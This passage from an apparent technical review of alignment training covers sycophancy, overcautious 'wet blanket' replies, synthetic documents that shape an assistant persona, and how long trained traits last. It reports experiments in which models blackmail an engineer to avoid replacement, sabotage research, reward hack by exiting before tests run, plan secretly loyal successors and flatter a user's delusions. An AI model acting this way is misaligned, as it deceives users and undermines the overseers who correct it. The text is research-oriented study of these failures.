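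*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports a test of this risk. The researchers took 1,000 questions that the models got wrong and had a user tentatively suggest the right answer. After fine-tuning on examples against sycophancy, three models accepted only 27 to 47 per cent of these corrections. When trained with the researchers' own reinforcement learning method, which trains the model's reasoning as well as its answers, the models accepted 65 to 80 per cent and still resisted false suggestions well.

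Another approach uses paired prompts that differ only in the user's opinion. Each question appears once with a user who favours the right answer and once with a user who favours a wrong one, and the target reply gives the same answer both times. Neither always agreeing nor always objecting fits such data. The model will probably learn to ignore the user's opinion, which is safer than contradicting it but still wastes information. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, the model is 60 per cent sure of A, and a user who is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the model, says B. The odds on A fall from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, or a probability of 27 per cent, so the model should switch to B.

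The training data therefore also needs cases in which the model should change its mind. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, built two kinds of preference pairs for DPO. In one, the model is right, the user suggests a wrong answer without any evidence, and the preferred reply keeps the right answer. In the other, the model is wrong, a reference note supports the right answer, and the preferred reply adopts it. The table shows how each kind of training changed Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of questions, in percentage points:

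| Training | Caving, facts about people and things | Accepting evidence | Caving, fact-checking | Accepting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | −32.9 | −53.7 |
| Accepting evidence | −26.4 | +11.5 | +4.2 | −12.5 |
| Both | −46.9 | +13.5 | −26.4 | +0.9 |

On the fact-checking questions, training the model only to resist pressure made it far less likely to accept good evidence. Training on both kinds of pairs avoided this. Across four models and four sets of questions, the combined training improved both behaviours in nine of the 16 cases. It worked least well for Qwen3-8B, which had resisted pressure best before training.

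Sycophancy and accepting reliable corrections may be hard to separate because models use some of the same internal parts for both. Ma and colleagues found that the neurons and attention heads involved overlapped substantially. When Shapira, Cheng and Orgad removed a small set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, the models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. Honest disagreement would then take a lot of training even if examples of it were common, because the model has to learn when to use an ability it already has.

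### Rewarding the right side

A reward can depend on who is right, giving one point for agreeing when the user is right or objecting when the user is wrong. In the example at the start of this section, a model that always agrees gets 800 points and a model that always objects gets 200. Training on that mix therefore pushes a model that can't tell who is right towards agreement, even though the reward is always accurate. If the user is wrong in half of the training conversations, always agreeing and always objecting both earn 500 points, and a model can improve only by learning to tell who is right.

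However, a balanced mix may also teach the model that users are wrong half the time. Suppose its own knowledge favours "the user is wrong" by three to one. In the balanced conversations, it should object. In use, where only one user in five is wrong, the odds fall to 3 × 1/4, a 43 per cent chance that the user is wrong. A model that kept its training habits would therefore object too often. A developer could train first on a balanced mix to teach the distinction, then on a realistic one to set the rate, though I know of no test of that schedule.

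This kind of reward requires a grader with access to the correct answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose a smaller correction for training on human preferences, which subtracts a penalty from the reward when a reply endorses a user's false belief. The penalty is just large enough to keep the model from becoming more sycophantic than it was before training. They prove that this correction changes the result of training as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. The developer still has to identify which users are wrong, because penalising agreement with users who are right would produce a contrarian model.

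*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) adapts Bayesian Truth Serum, a method for scoring survey responses, to try to train without a known answer. Each sampled reply comes with a prediction of how the other samples will answer, and a reply gets a higher reward if its answer is more common than predicted. Under certain assumptions, and with enough samples, honest replies get higher rewards on average than replies that copy the user's view. The proof covers only the rewards, so it doesn't guarantee that training will produce an honest model.

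If another model does the grading, its instructions matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness penalised replies that "challenge the user's position". The researchers then trained a small Llama model twice for each of 20 values, once with criteria that favoured the value and once with criteria that favoured its opposite. Favouring the value led to more inappropriate agreement in all 20 cases, averaging 39.9 per cent against 36.9 for the opposite. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values that were likely to show it, but the result suggests how a developer could reward flattery by accident.

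Letting a model reason before it answers again may also help. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that a model allowed to do this can correct its own mistakes after a bare challenge, whereas one restricted to a short reply is more likely to give in. This may not work for every model. In the 2025 experiment with tentative corrections, step-by-step reasoning made an older Llama model more receptive to correct suggestions but also helped it rationalise wrong ones.

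### How recent models compare

The best recent models resist mistaken objections well on technical questions. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models correct student work on the forces in structures, with a question in which the student insisted that the work was wrong. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the work in 98.5 per cent of cases, GPT-6 Astra in 96.5, Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5 and Claude Opus 5 in 90.5. The older Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 70.5 per cent. A model that approved everything would score 100 per cent, so interpreting these results also requires a test of whether the same models notice errors in students' work.

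Models do less well in ordinary conversation. *FIGS* reports sycophancy failure rates ranging from 26.2 per cent for Grok 4.6 to 64.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had confirmed 89.5 per cent of the correct student work. The accuracy prompt described earlier reduced Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate to 7.4 per cent, but the model then withheld deserved validation in 41.8 per cent of conversations, up from 5.5 per cent. GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate fell from 27.4 to 3.1 per cent, while the share of conversations in which it withheld deserved validation rose less, from 0.9 to 15.5 per cent.

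Information about the user can also make a model more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 somewhat older models with and without a one-paragraph user profile before the question. The profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A test without a profile may therefore underestimate how sycophantic an assistant with memory will be.

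Rates from different tests aren't directly comparable. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that each benchmark fixes the number of turns, the wording of the pushback and whether the user names another answer. Yao and colleagues' results show how much naming another answer can matter.

Few tests measure both resistance to bad suggestions and openness to good ones. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested both by giving a model wrong suggestions on questions it had first got right, and correct answers on an equal number it had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 per cent of the suggestions when they came from the user, and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 per cent. When the same suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 adopted only 27 per cent and Sonnet 5 adopted 98 per cent. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also seems to ignore many corrections it should accept.

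Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but gives slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

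## Writing the missing text into the training data

The methods described so far change a model after it has been trained on web text, but a developer can also change the training text itself. Web text rarely shows an assistant that is at ease with being switched off, or one that kindly tells users they are wrong. A developer can use another model to write such text, then add it to the training data. These *synthetic documents* are articles, lectures or stories rather than chats with a user, and the model learns from them as it does from any other text.

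### How to make the documents

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic makes such documents from Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to think and behave. Claude first lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. It then splits these into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI. Claude drafts several documents for each subtype, and a fresh copy of Claude reviews and rewrites every draft. It would be hard to get enough variety without the layers of types and subtypes.

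Under the instructions, Claude should write some critical and neutral documents as well as favourable ones. It must not invent facts about the world, and must avoid overused names such as Chen and Smith. Any words a document attributes to Claude must fit the constitution, because a model trained on the document may learn to behave as quoted.

The documents don't need to look very realistic. *Believe It or Not* (2025), which studies how well models learn false facts from synthetic documents, started with documents that had inconsistencies, vague statements and unfilled placeholders. It found that making them more consistent and direct improved learning substantially, while making them more realistic mattered much less. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents also made little difference.

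### Why a description can change conduct

A training conversation shows the Assistant doing something, whereas most synthetic documents only describe what it does. If training works by giving the model evidence about the Assistant's character, both should count. A model has to learn something about how AI systems behave to predict text about them, and it can then use what it learned to predict the reply to a prompt that begins "You are an AI assistant".

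For some traits, a description could provide far more evidence than a demonstration. By the earlier calculation, one answer with a stated confidence provides only about 0.12 bits of evidence that the speaker is calibrated. A sentence saying that the Assistant is right about 70 per cent of the time when it claims 70 per cent confidence could provide all 10 bits needed for a one-in-a-thousand persona, if the model treats the sentence as true. But that description wouldn't help the model recognise which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

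Kutasov and colleagues compared the two formats by converting each set of documents into chats in which a user asks about the Assistant's values and the Assistant replies with the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the chats, though the difference was smaller on open-ended questions. The researchers suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, while a chat containing an unfamiliar claim might teach the model that the Assistant makes things up.

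A model might also learn to recite a description without acting on it. In these experiments, models that remembered the constitution better also tended to behave better, which is some evidence against pure recitation. However, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they think. They had learned about a character called Claude without fully identifying as that character.

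### Adding good examples or removing bad ones

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, January 2026) reported the first controlled test of whether text about AI affects how a model behaves. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model was trained on ordinary text. For another, they removed the documents about AI or hostile machines such as HAL 9000, about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which added about 1 per cent more data and showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other.

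The researchers tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between an aligned action and a misaligned one, meaning one that goes against what the developers want. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' specification, or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values. For 2,671 of the questions, other models had written an average of about 2,800 good and 2,800 bad documents describing similar situations. The remaining 1,503 questions had no matching documents. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action:

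| Text used in training | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents cut the odds of a misaligned choice by a factor of about eight, while the bad ones raised them by only about a quarter. We would expect roughly this if the web already contains many examples of badly behaved AI systems and few of good ones, because another bad example would add little. But random guessing would score 50 per cent, so the scores of 45 and 51 per cent may partly reflect models that could barely distinguish the two actions.

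The fall from 40 to 6 per cent shows that the model hadn't simply memorised answers to particular questions. The test of generalisation is still fairly easy, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format and on the same kinds of risk.

Adding examples of AIs behaving well worked much better than removing text about AI, and doing both worked about as well as adding alone. Tice and colleagues point out that the filtered model had read almost nothing about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The added examples often showed an AI considering the bad action and explained why it chose the good one.

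Filtering can also fail because a model can infer what the developer removed. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, built an artificial world of drugs and their effects. A text could warn that drug B causes heart failure, but a text that told someone which drug to use to cause it counted as harmful. The researchers removed all the harmful texts and trained a small model to refuse such requests. When an attacker wrote the first word of its reply, the model still gave harmful answers 31 per cent of the time, because it could reverse the warnings. Removing the warnings too made the model almost completely safe, but its accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73 to 54 per cent.

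A third approach kept the warnings and added a short safety verdict after each passage of training text. The model then gave harmful answers to 8 per cent of these attacks and got 75 per cent of the harmless questions right. The verdicts also appeared in post-training and in the model's own replies, so the comparison isn't purely between removing and adding text.

Post-training narrowed the differences that Tice and colleagues had found but didn't remove them. All their models had the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained on good documents. But the safety examples in post-training were mostly about refusing harmful requests from users. Examples aimed at deception or power-seeking by the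 AI might have narrowed the gap further.

### When bad examples help

The model trained on text about badly behaved AI did worst before post-training. Afterwards, it chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary text, but more often than the model trained on good documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on descriptions of bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier to remove later.

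Li and colleagues found this effect in 2025 when they added text from 4chan to pretraining and then made the models less toxic. They examined a possible cause in a toy network that had only four internal dimensions to represent 12 features, so the features had to overlap. They measured a feature's entanglement by its highest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and adding examples of them reduced the overlap. Less overlap would make bad behaviour easier to suppress without affecting other behaviour.

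As with steering, too much bad text reduced the benefit for DPO. Toxicity on one benchmark was lowest with 15 per cent 4chan text and rose at 20 per cent.

This explanation only partly fits the result from *Alignment Pretraining*. It requires post-training that pushes against the bad behaviour, and most of that paper's safety examples concerned something else. The explanation fits a similar result from OpenAI even less well.

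OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports an experiment with a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents from *Alignment Pretraining* and another on 230,000 of the bad ones, about 340 million tokens per set. They then trained both copies, and a third copy trained on neither set, to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. In chat tests, the two copies trained on documents did at least as well as the third. The copy trained on bad documents did best on a test of concern for human well-being, and the copy trained on good documents did best on a test of blackmail.

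OpenAI suggests that either kind of document makes alignment more salient to the model, which might then learn good behaviour faster in reinforcement learning. It also raises the less welcome possibility that the documents make a model better at recognising tests. Another possibility is that a document about bad behaviour can still make clear that the behaviour is bad. One of the bad documents is a news feature about an AI monitor that fails to report a security flaw, and it discusses what the failure means for designing safer systems.

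Training a model on bad examples is still risky. When Tice and colleagues inserted the bad documents only late in training, the models remained more misaligned after post-training.

### Teaching the reasons for conduct

The good documents in *Alignment Pretraining* both reported and explained an AI's choices. Kutasov and colleagues give some evidence that such explanations matter. They studied scenarios in which Claude could sabotage research, frame a colleague, or blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this in 22 per cent of trials.

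They first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the Assistant behaved well. This reduced misconduct only to 15 per cent. They then generated answers with a prompt that encouraged the Assistant to discuss its values, and trained the model on those answers without the prompt. The actions were as good as before, but the answers contained more ethical reasoning, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on about 85 million tokens of such examples lowered it to about 1 per cent.

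Conversations in which the *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the Assistant gave advice worked just as well with only 3 million tokens. In one, a security engineer at a power company asks whether automated defences should be able to act on more of the network without human approval. The Assistant explains the trade-offs and says the company's staff should decide.

The experiments don't fully separate the effect of good reasons from the effect of good writing. In the last step of preparing the advice conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent, but the rewriting may have improved much besides the reasons.

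Synthetic documents had a large effect too. Training on more than 300 million tokens of documents about the constitution, including some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60 per cent to 25 per cent. When the training put more emphasis on stories about admirable AI characters, the rate fell from 65 per cent to 19 per cent. Neither the documents nor the stories were specifically about blackmail. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations and showed how the character kept calm, set boundaries and dealt with self-criticism. The researchers don't know whether these details mattered or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked.

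One proposed explanation for Claude's misbehavior is that its post-training contained few examples of acting as an agent, so it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI characters in dramatic stories. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as we would expect from the persona selection model.

### A persona in every part of pretraining

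In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried to give the model the persona itself during pretraining, not just descriptions of well-behaved AI. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm and relationships. Another model read the opening of each selected document and wrote a short first-person reflection on it in light of the constitution. A special marker introduced each reflection, and the same marker introduced the Assistant's replies in post-training.

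The researchers added reflections to about 10 per cent of the documents in a corpus of 500 billion tokens. Half the text in these documents came from ones that a classifier had flagged as harmful, and the other half came from harmless ones chosen at random. The reflections averaged 53 tokens, so they made up only 0.55 per cent of the training text. The model learned to write each reflection, but the researchers prevented it from using the reflection to predict the rest of the document.

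At this point the persona is one of many that the model can imitate. Post-training has to connect it to the Assistant, a step that Minder and colleagues call *persona binding*. They fine-tuned their models on 300,000 conversations with answers written from the same constitution. The reflections should raise the persona's prior, and the matching answers provide evidence that the Assistant is this persona.

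The binding mattered a lot on AIRiskDilemmas, a test of moral dilemmas that the training didn't cover. In one dilemma, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and can either report them or hide them so that patients keep access to the drug. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on reflections throughout pretraining made fewer risky choices, but only if the post-training answers matched the persona. Using the special marker in post-training made little difference.

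The researchers also removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then checked whether the model still cited that article. The model trained on reflections cited it 21 per cent as often as it had with the full set of examples, while a model trained without reflections never did. So the Assistant had learned something from pretraining, though citing an article is much easier than following it.

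Post-training alone didn't have the same effect. The researchers varied the share of safety examples from none to 60 per cent (180,000 conversations), which hardly changed the models' choices in the dilemmas. Models trained on reflections from the start still did better. But the safety examples mostly concerned harmful requests, so post-training on moral dilemmas might have had more effect.

The reflections' point of view also mattered. In smaller experiments, a model trained with third-person reflections scored about the same on questions about the constitution as a model trained without any reflections. This seems to conflict with *Alignment Pretraining*, where descriptions of other AI systems worked well. The results may differ because those documents were about AI systems in situations like the ones in the test, which made them obviously relevant to an AI assistant, whereas a third-person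 comment on an ordinary web page is not.

### How early the text has to come

If text added late in training works as well as text included from the start, a developer can add a trait to an existing base model instead of training a new one. Tice and colleagues found that late text worked nearly as well. After post-training, a model trained on good documents throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2 per cent of the time. A model trained on them only in a short extra stage at the end, with about a tenth as much synthetic text, chose it 15.2 per cent of the time.

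Minder and colleagues found the opposite for values when they compared reflections spread through pretraining with the same reflections added only in midtraining. The model trained on them only in midtraining did no better on the moral dilemmas than one never trained on them, and it gained very little on questions about the constitution. But it resisted harmful requests at least as well as the model trained on the reflections from the start.

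The early model's lead on the dilemmas grew from about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, to 19 points in the larger one. Small experiments might therefore underestimate the value of early text. But this compares only two sizes, and all the small models did about equally well on this test, so we can't say much about a model hundreds of times larger.

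The two studies tested quite different things. Most of the questions in *Alignment Pretraining* came with thousands of matching documents, and the others were similar. Minder and colleagues' questions about the constitution each have four reasonable-sounding options. In one, a town wants more households to join its composting scheme. The right answer is to publish the evidence and let people choose. The wrong answers are to enrol everyone automatically, to give people a free caddy before asking them to pledge, or to shame them by comparing them with their neighbours. A model needs to have learned a principle against manipulation to recognise what is wrong with the free caddy.

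A simple explanation would be that late text is enough for situations close to the documents, and that values need early text to apply more widely. The table compares tests of text added after most or all of pretraining:

| Study | What the test measured | Benefit of adding good text late |
|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Choices in situations like those in the documents | Nearly as large as adding it throughout |
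| Minder and colleagues | Resistance to harmful requests | At least as large as adding it from the start |
| Minder and colleagues | Choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas | None |
| OpenAI | Behaviour as an agent | No consistent benefit |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Blackmail, which the documents didn't target | Large |

The last row is an exception, because Anthropic's documents came after pretraining and still improved behaviour in situations they didn't target. This could be because the documents explained a whole character, or because Anthropic's models were probably much larger than the others. Anthropic didn't compare early and late documents, so early ones might have worked even better.

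The studies also used different training methods. Minder and colleagues trained their late model only on the reflections during midtraining, with the surrounding documents as context. *Alignment Pretraining* mixed whole synthetic documents with other text. Neither study repeated its main training runs with different random seeds, because each run is expensive.

Even for refusals, the best time to introduce them depends on how people use the model. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced refusals, warning labels and rewritten versions of harmful text at the start, after 20 per cent of training or after 60 per cent. With ordinary sampling, the base models were safest when the first 20 or 60 per cent of training used only safe text. But when the researchers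 used the warning labels to discard dangerous continuations during generation, introducing the interventions at the start worked best. A base model trained only on safe text throughout was the least safe under ordinary sampling, which is further evidence against relying on filtering alone.

### Adding an association and breaking one

Some traits may be hard to instil this way because the model has already learned something that conflicts with them. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this in *Shallow Beliefs* with reward hacking, exploiting flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the task. Models that learn to reward hack often become misaligned in other ways. If that happens because the model associates cheating with bad characters, training it on documents that present cheating as acceptable might prevent it.

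The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. Next, they trained it on coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. It learned to cheat, and models trained on the documents became more misaligned than models that had never read them, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Describing cheating as acceptable in the prompt during the coding training did prevent the wider misalignment.

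In a second experiment, documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical opinions that had no earlier connection to it. Models that learned to cheat then adopted those opinions. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can create a new association but do not easily break an old one, even when the model appears to have accepted the new view.

The good documents in *Alignment Pretraining* did seem to weaken an existing association between AI and bad behaviour. But that study mainly asked models to choose between two actions, while Jose and Stastny looked at what models learned from later training. The *Alignment Pretraining* documents also failed to prevent emergent misalignment.

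This could matter for an assistant that is both warm and frank. If a model has learned that warm people let mistakes pass, documents about warm people who correct mistakes would have to break that association. Otherwise, the model might describe itself as frank and still become less frank when a developer trains it to be warm.

### What the added text costs

People have to write very little. Minder and colleagues wrote a constitution and guidelines, and six reviewers wrote 120 reviews of sample reflections to help calibrate a model that judged the rest. Most of the cost is computing time. Generating about 51 million reflections took about 13,000 GPU-hours, twice the 6,300 needed to pretrain the 3-billion-parameter model. At the same rate, generating reflections for a corpus of 6 trillion tokens would take about 156,000 GPU-hours. That is a lot for a university but affordable for a large AI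 company.

Each full training run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on H100 GPUs. The extra stage at the end used only a billion tokens, which would take around 40 hours at the same rate, not counting the time needed to write the documents. Adding the text late takes so much less compute that a developer might reasonably try it first, even if adding it early works better.

The added text may also make a model slightly less capable. Tice and colleagues' model trained on good documents throughout averaged 45 per cent across seven tests of general ability, while the one trained on ordinary text averaged 49 per cent. Models given the documents late in training averaged 47 per cent. There was only one run of each kind, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

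None of these studies measured whether the added text reduces the number of post-training examples a trait needs. They compared models after a fixed amount of post-training, so they don't show directly whether a scarcity of relevant text makes a trait take more training.

### Calibration and disagreement

Nobody seems to have published a trial of synthetic documents aimed at calibration or honest disagreement. Tice and colleagues' questions covered sycophancy among many other topics, but their main results combine all the topics. Minder and colleagues' constitution has a section on honesty and knowledge, and truthfulness ranked among their early models' highest values, but a model can value truthfulness without being calibrated or correcting a user who is wrong. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) used the method to train Llama 3.1 8B to be compassionate, so it isn't limited to the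 usual safety traits.

The closest work on calibration uses examples instead of documents. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) fine-tuned a model on 540 synthetic cases, some with no knowable answer. Half of the unknowable cases came with a detailed set of indicators that predicted nothing. Each of these had a matching case in which the indicators settled the question, so the model couldn't succeed by distrusting every detailed set.

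The researchers then tested the model on cryptocurrency, sport and weather, using a score on which 100 means perfect separation of knowable from unknowable questions and 0 means chance. The main run scored 100, 100 and 83. Five repeats with different random seeds scored between 62 and 100. A few hundred examples were therefore enough, but this is an easier problem than calibration in general. Unlike examples of confidence in trivia answers, these examples can train any model, because whether anyone can know next week's weather from a given set of indicators doesn't depend on which model is answering.

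Synthetic documents could at most teach a model that the Assistant reports its confidence honestly. A reward based on the model's own answers, like the one Damani and colleagues used, could then teach it which confidence numbers to report.

Honest disagreement looks better suited to added text, because a reflection in the middle of a document is already a reply to somebody else's words. The reflection could politely correct a factual mistake or accept a good argument against a common belief. The web has plenty of both for a model to reply to, but the model would need to tell them apart, and its errors would also go into the training data.

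## Whether a trained trait lasts

A model that shows a trait can later lose it, either during a long conversation or through further training. A long conversation adds evidence about what sort of character is speaking without changing the model's weights, while further training changes the weights.

A model that shows a trait in 95 per cent of its replies and one that shows it in 99.9 per cent look much alike in a short test, but their log odds of showing the trait are about 2.9 and 6.9. By the formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted, bringing the second model down to even odds would take more than twice as much contrary evidence. This suggests that a developer who wants a trait to last should keep training after it seems secure.

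### The elasticity argument

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that more training can make a trait less durable. A language model can compress text by giving likely texts short codes, so the paper treats a chat model as a compressor for a huge pretraining corpus and a much smaller set of post-training examples. Because the model has limited capacity, fitting new text means fitting some of the old text less well.

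Call the pretraining set D₁ and the post-training set D₂, and suppose a developer adds a small third set, D₃. Ji and colleagues derive that as D₃ grows, the fit to both older sets gets worse, and that up to a constant factor

(rate of loss on D₂) / (rate of loss on D₁) ≈ (size of D₁) / (size of D₂)

If the pretraining set is 10,000 times larger than the post-training set, the model's fit to the post-training examples worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. They call the model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour *elasticity*.

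The theorem describes a model that compresses all three sets together as well as its size allows. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the new text and doesn't balance it against the old corpus. The proof also requires the texts in each set to follow a Pareto distribution, which the researchers consider the main limitation of their theory. The result depends on the size of each set, not on which traits the set contains, so it gives no reason to expect a pirate voice to last longer than calibration.

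In one experiment, the researchers tested whether undoing training is easier than continuing it. They fine-tuned three Llama models on datasets split into three parts, saving a checkpoint after each part. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the replies of later ones (forwards), and later checkpoints on the replies of earlier ones (backwards). Going backwards gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the smallest gap was only 0.0002. But the two directions used different text. If later checkpoints wrote less predictable replies, going forwards would give a higher loss even without elasticity.

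In a second experiment, closer to a developer's problem, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe replies, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models with more positive training scored higher before the opposite training but lower after it. Their scores fell steeply at first and then levelled off. The initial fall was steeper in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones. It was also steeper in TinyLlama, a small model, after 3 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 2 trillion.

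If that last result holds generally, traits will become harder to keep as pretraining corpora grow. But larger or longer-trained models may simply learn faster from any example, including a bad one. That wouldn't obviously explain why more positive training led to worse final scores, the result that conflicts most directly with the log-odds calculation.

### Why varied examples may last longer

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give a different explanation. When a model learns to imitate new examples, their probability rises and the probability of other replies has to fall. The replies the model already gives most often lose the most. In the simplest version of the theory, with one-token replies, the share S of good replies changes in proportion to

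S(1 − S) × [d − S·c₊ + (1 − S)·c₋]

Here d measures how far the new examples favour good replies over bad ones. The terms c₊ and c₋ measure how concentrated the good and bad replies are. Each is 1 if the replies are always the same and 0.1 if ten different replies are equally likely.

Suppose 90 per cent of a model's replies are good, the bad ones are spread over ten possibilities, and the new training is unrelated to the trait, so d is about zero. If the good replies are always the same, the bracket is −0.89. If they are spread over ten possibilities, it is −0.08, so the trait still weakens, but about 11 times more slowly.

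Unlike elasticity, this effect depends on the model's current replies and not directly on the size of the pretraining corpus. It also works in both directions. Huang and colleagues trained models to give safe replies and then unsafe ones, and separately trained them on misaligned replies and then harmless ones. In both tests, the models quickly returned to their starting behaviour, however long the first stage lasted.

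The researchers also compared four sets of safety examples, ranging from a single fixed template to a wide variety of styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safe behaviour faster, even when the later training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. This matters for rare traits because developers often have to generate the examples by machine, which can easily make them sound alike.

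A model can return to its original behaviour without fully returning to its original state. Researchers trained behaviours into models, trained them out until the scores matched the original ones, and then trained them in again. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the models relearned, which elasticity doesn't explain. Faster relearning should make a lost trait easier to restore, but it applies to bad traits too. Models that had been misaligned and then corrected became misaligned again after only a few steps of bad training.

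These models had 2 to 8 billion parameters and were fine-tuned on limited data, and the researchers couldn't directly measure the quantities in their theory. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends elasticity to individual examples and argues that those furthest from the aligned model's own predictions do most to bring back the old behaviour. If so, a developer could protect a trait by leaving some of those examples out of later training.

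Some traits have lasted better. OpenAI's model with beneficial traits was harder to corrupt with bad medical advice, and the effects of text added in pretraining partly remained after post-training.

### Drift during conversations

A model's character can also change without further training. To measure this, *The Assistant Axis* had three chat models play 275 roles, such as editor, bard and ghost. It then built an axis like a persona vector, subtracting the average activation across the roles from the average during ordinary replies. The axis therefore points from role-play towards the default Assistant.

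Steering two base models along this direction changed how they completed sentences such as "My job is to". The completions more often described supportive professionals, like therapists and consultants, and less often described a religious or spiritual purpose. Post-training therefore seems to build the Assistant largely from helpful human characters that the model learned in pretraining.

The researchers looked for drift by having other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The chat models stayed close to the default Assistant when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

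The model's position depended mostly on what the user had just said, although the word "drift" suggests gradual erosion. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the position of the next reply. Ordinary requests could also bring the Assistant back. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B played an information broker who helped with insider trading. After several practical questions, it refused the next harmful request in half of the samples.

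As a model drifts, it can stop disagreeing honestly with the user. In another conversation, a simulated user kept insisting that Qwen was conscious. Qwen hedged at first, but when the user later mentioned that their family was worried, Qwen assured the user that they weren't losing touch with reality and called them a pioneer.

The researchers tried to prevent this with *activation capping*, which stops the model's activations from moving too far from the Assistant:

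h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis (scaled to length 1), ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 10, the formula moves an activation at 7 up to 10 and leaves one at 12 unchanged.

With capping, Qwen hedged appropriately with the same user. On 1,100 prompts meant to draw a model into a harmful persona, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. Without capping, such prompts worked at least 65 per cent of the time, so more than a quarter would still work. The researchers also used these same tests to pick the best of many settings, so the result may be better than it would be on new prompts.

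Capping preserves the default Assistant, which may not be the character a developer wants. The pirate is among the roles least like Qwen's default, so capping might weaken a pirate persona unless the developer first remeasures the axis on the pirate model. The experiments used simulated users and did not test frontier or reasoning models.

### Are rare traits lost first?

None of these studies compares how long rare and common traits last. The answer may depend on how later training weakens a trait. Suppose a common trait starts with a probability of one in ten and a rare one with a probability of one in 1,000, and a developer trains both up to 95 per cent. The table shows two ways in which they might then decline:

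| Effect of later training | Common trait | Rare trait |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers both log odds by 2.57 | 59% | 59% |
| Reverses half of each trait's gain in log odds | 59% | 12% |

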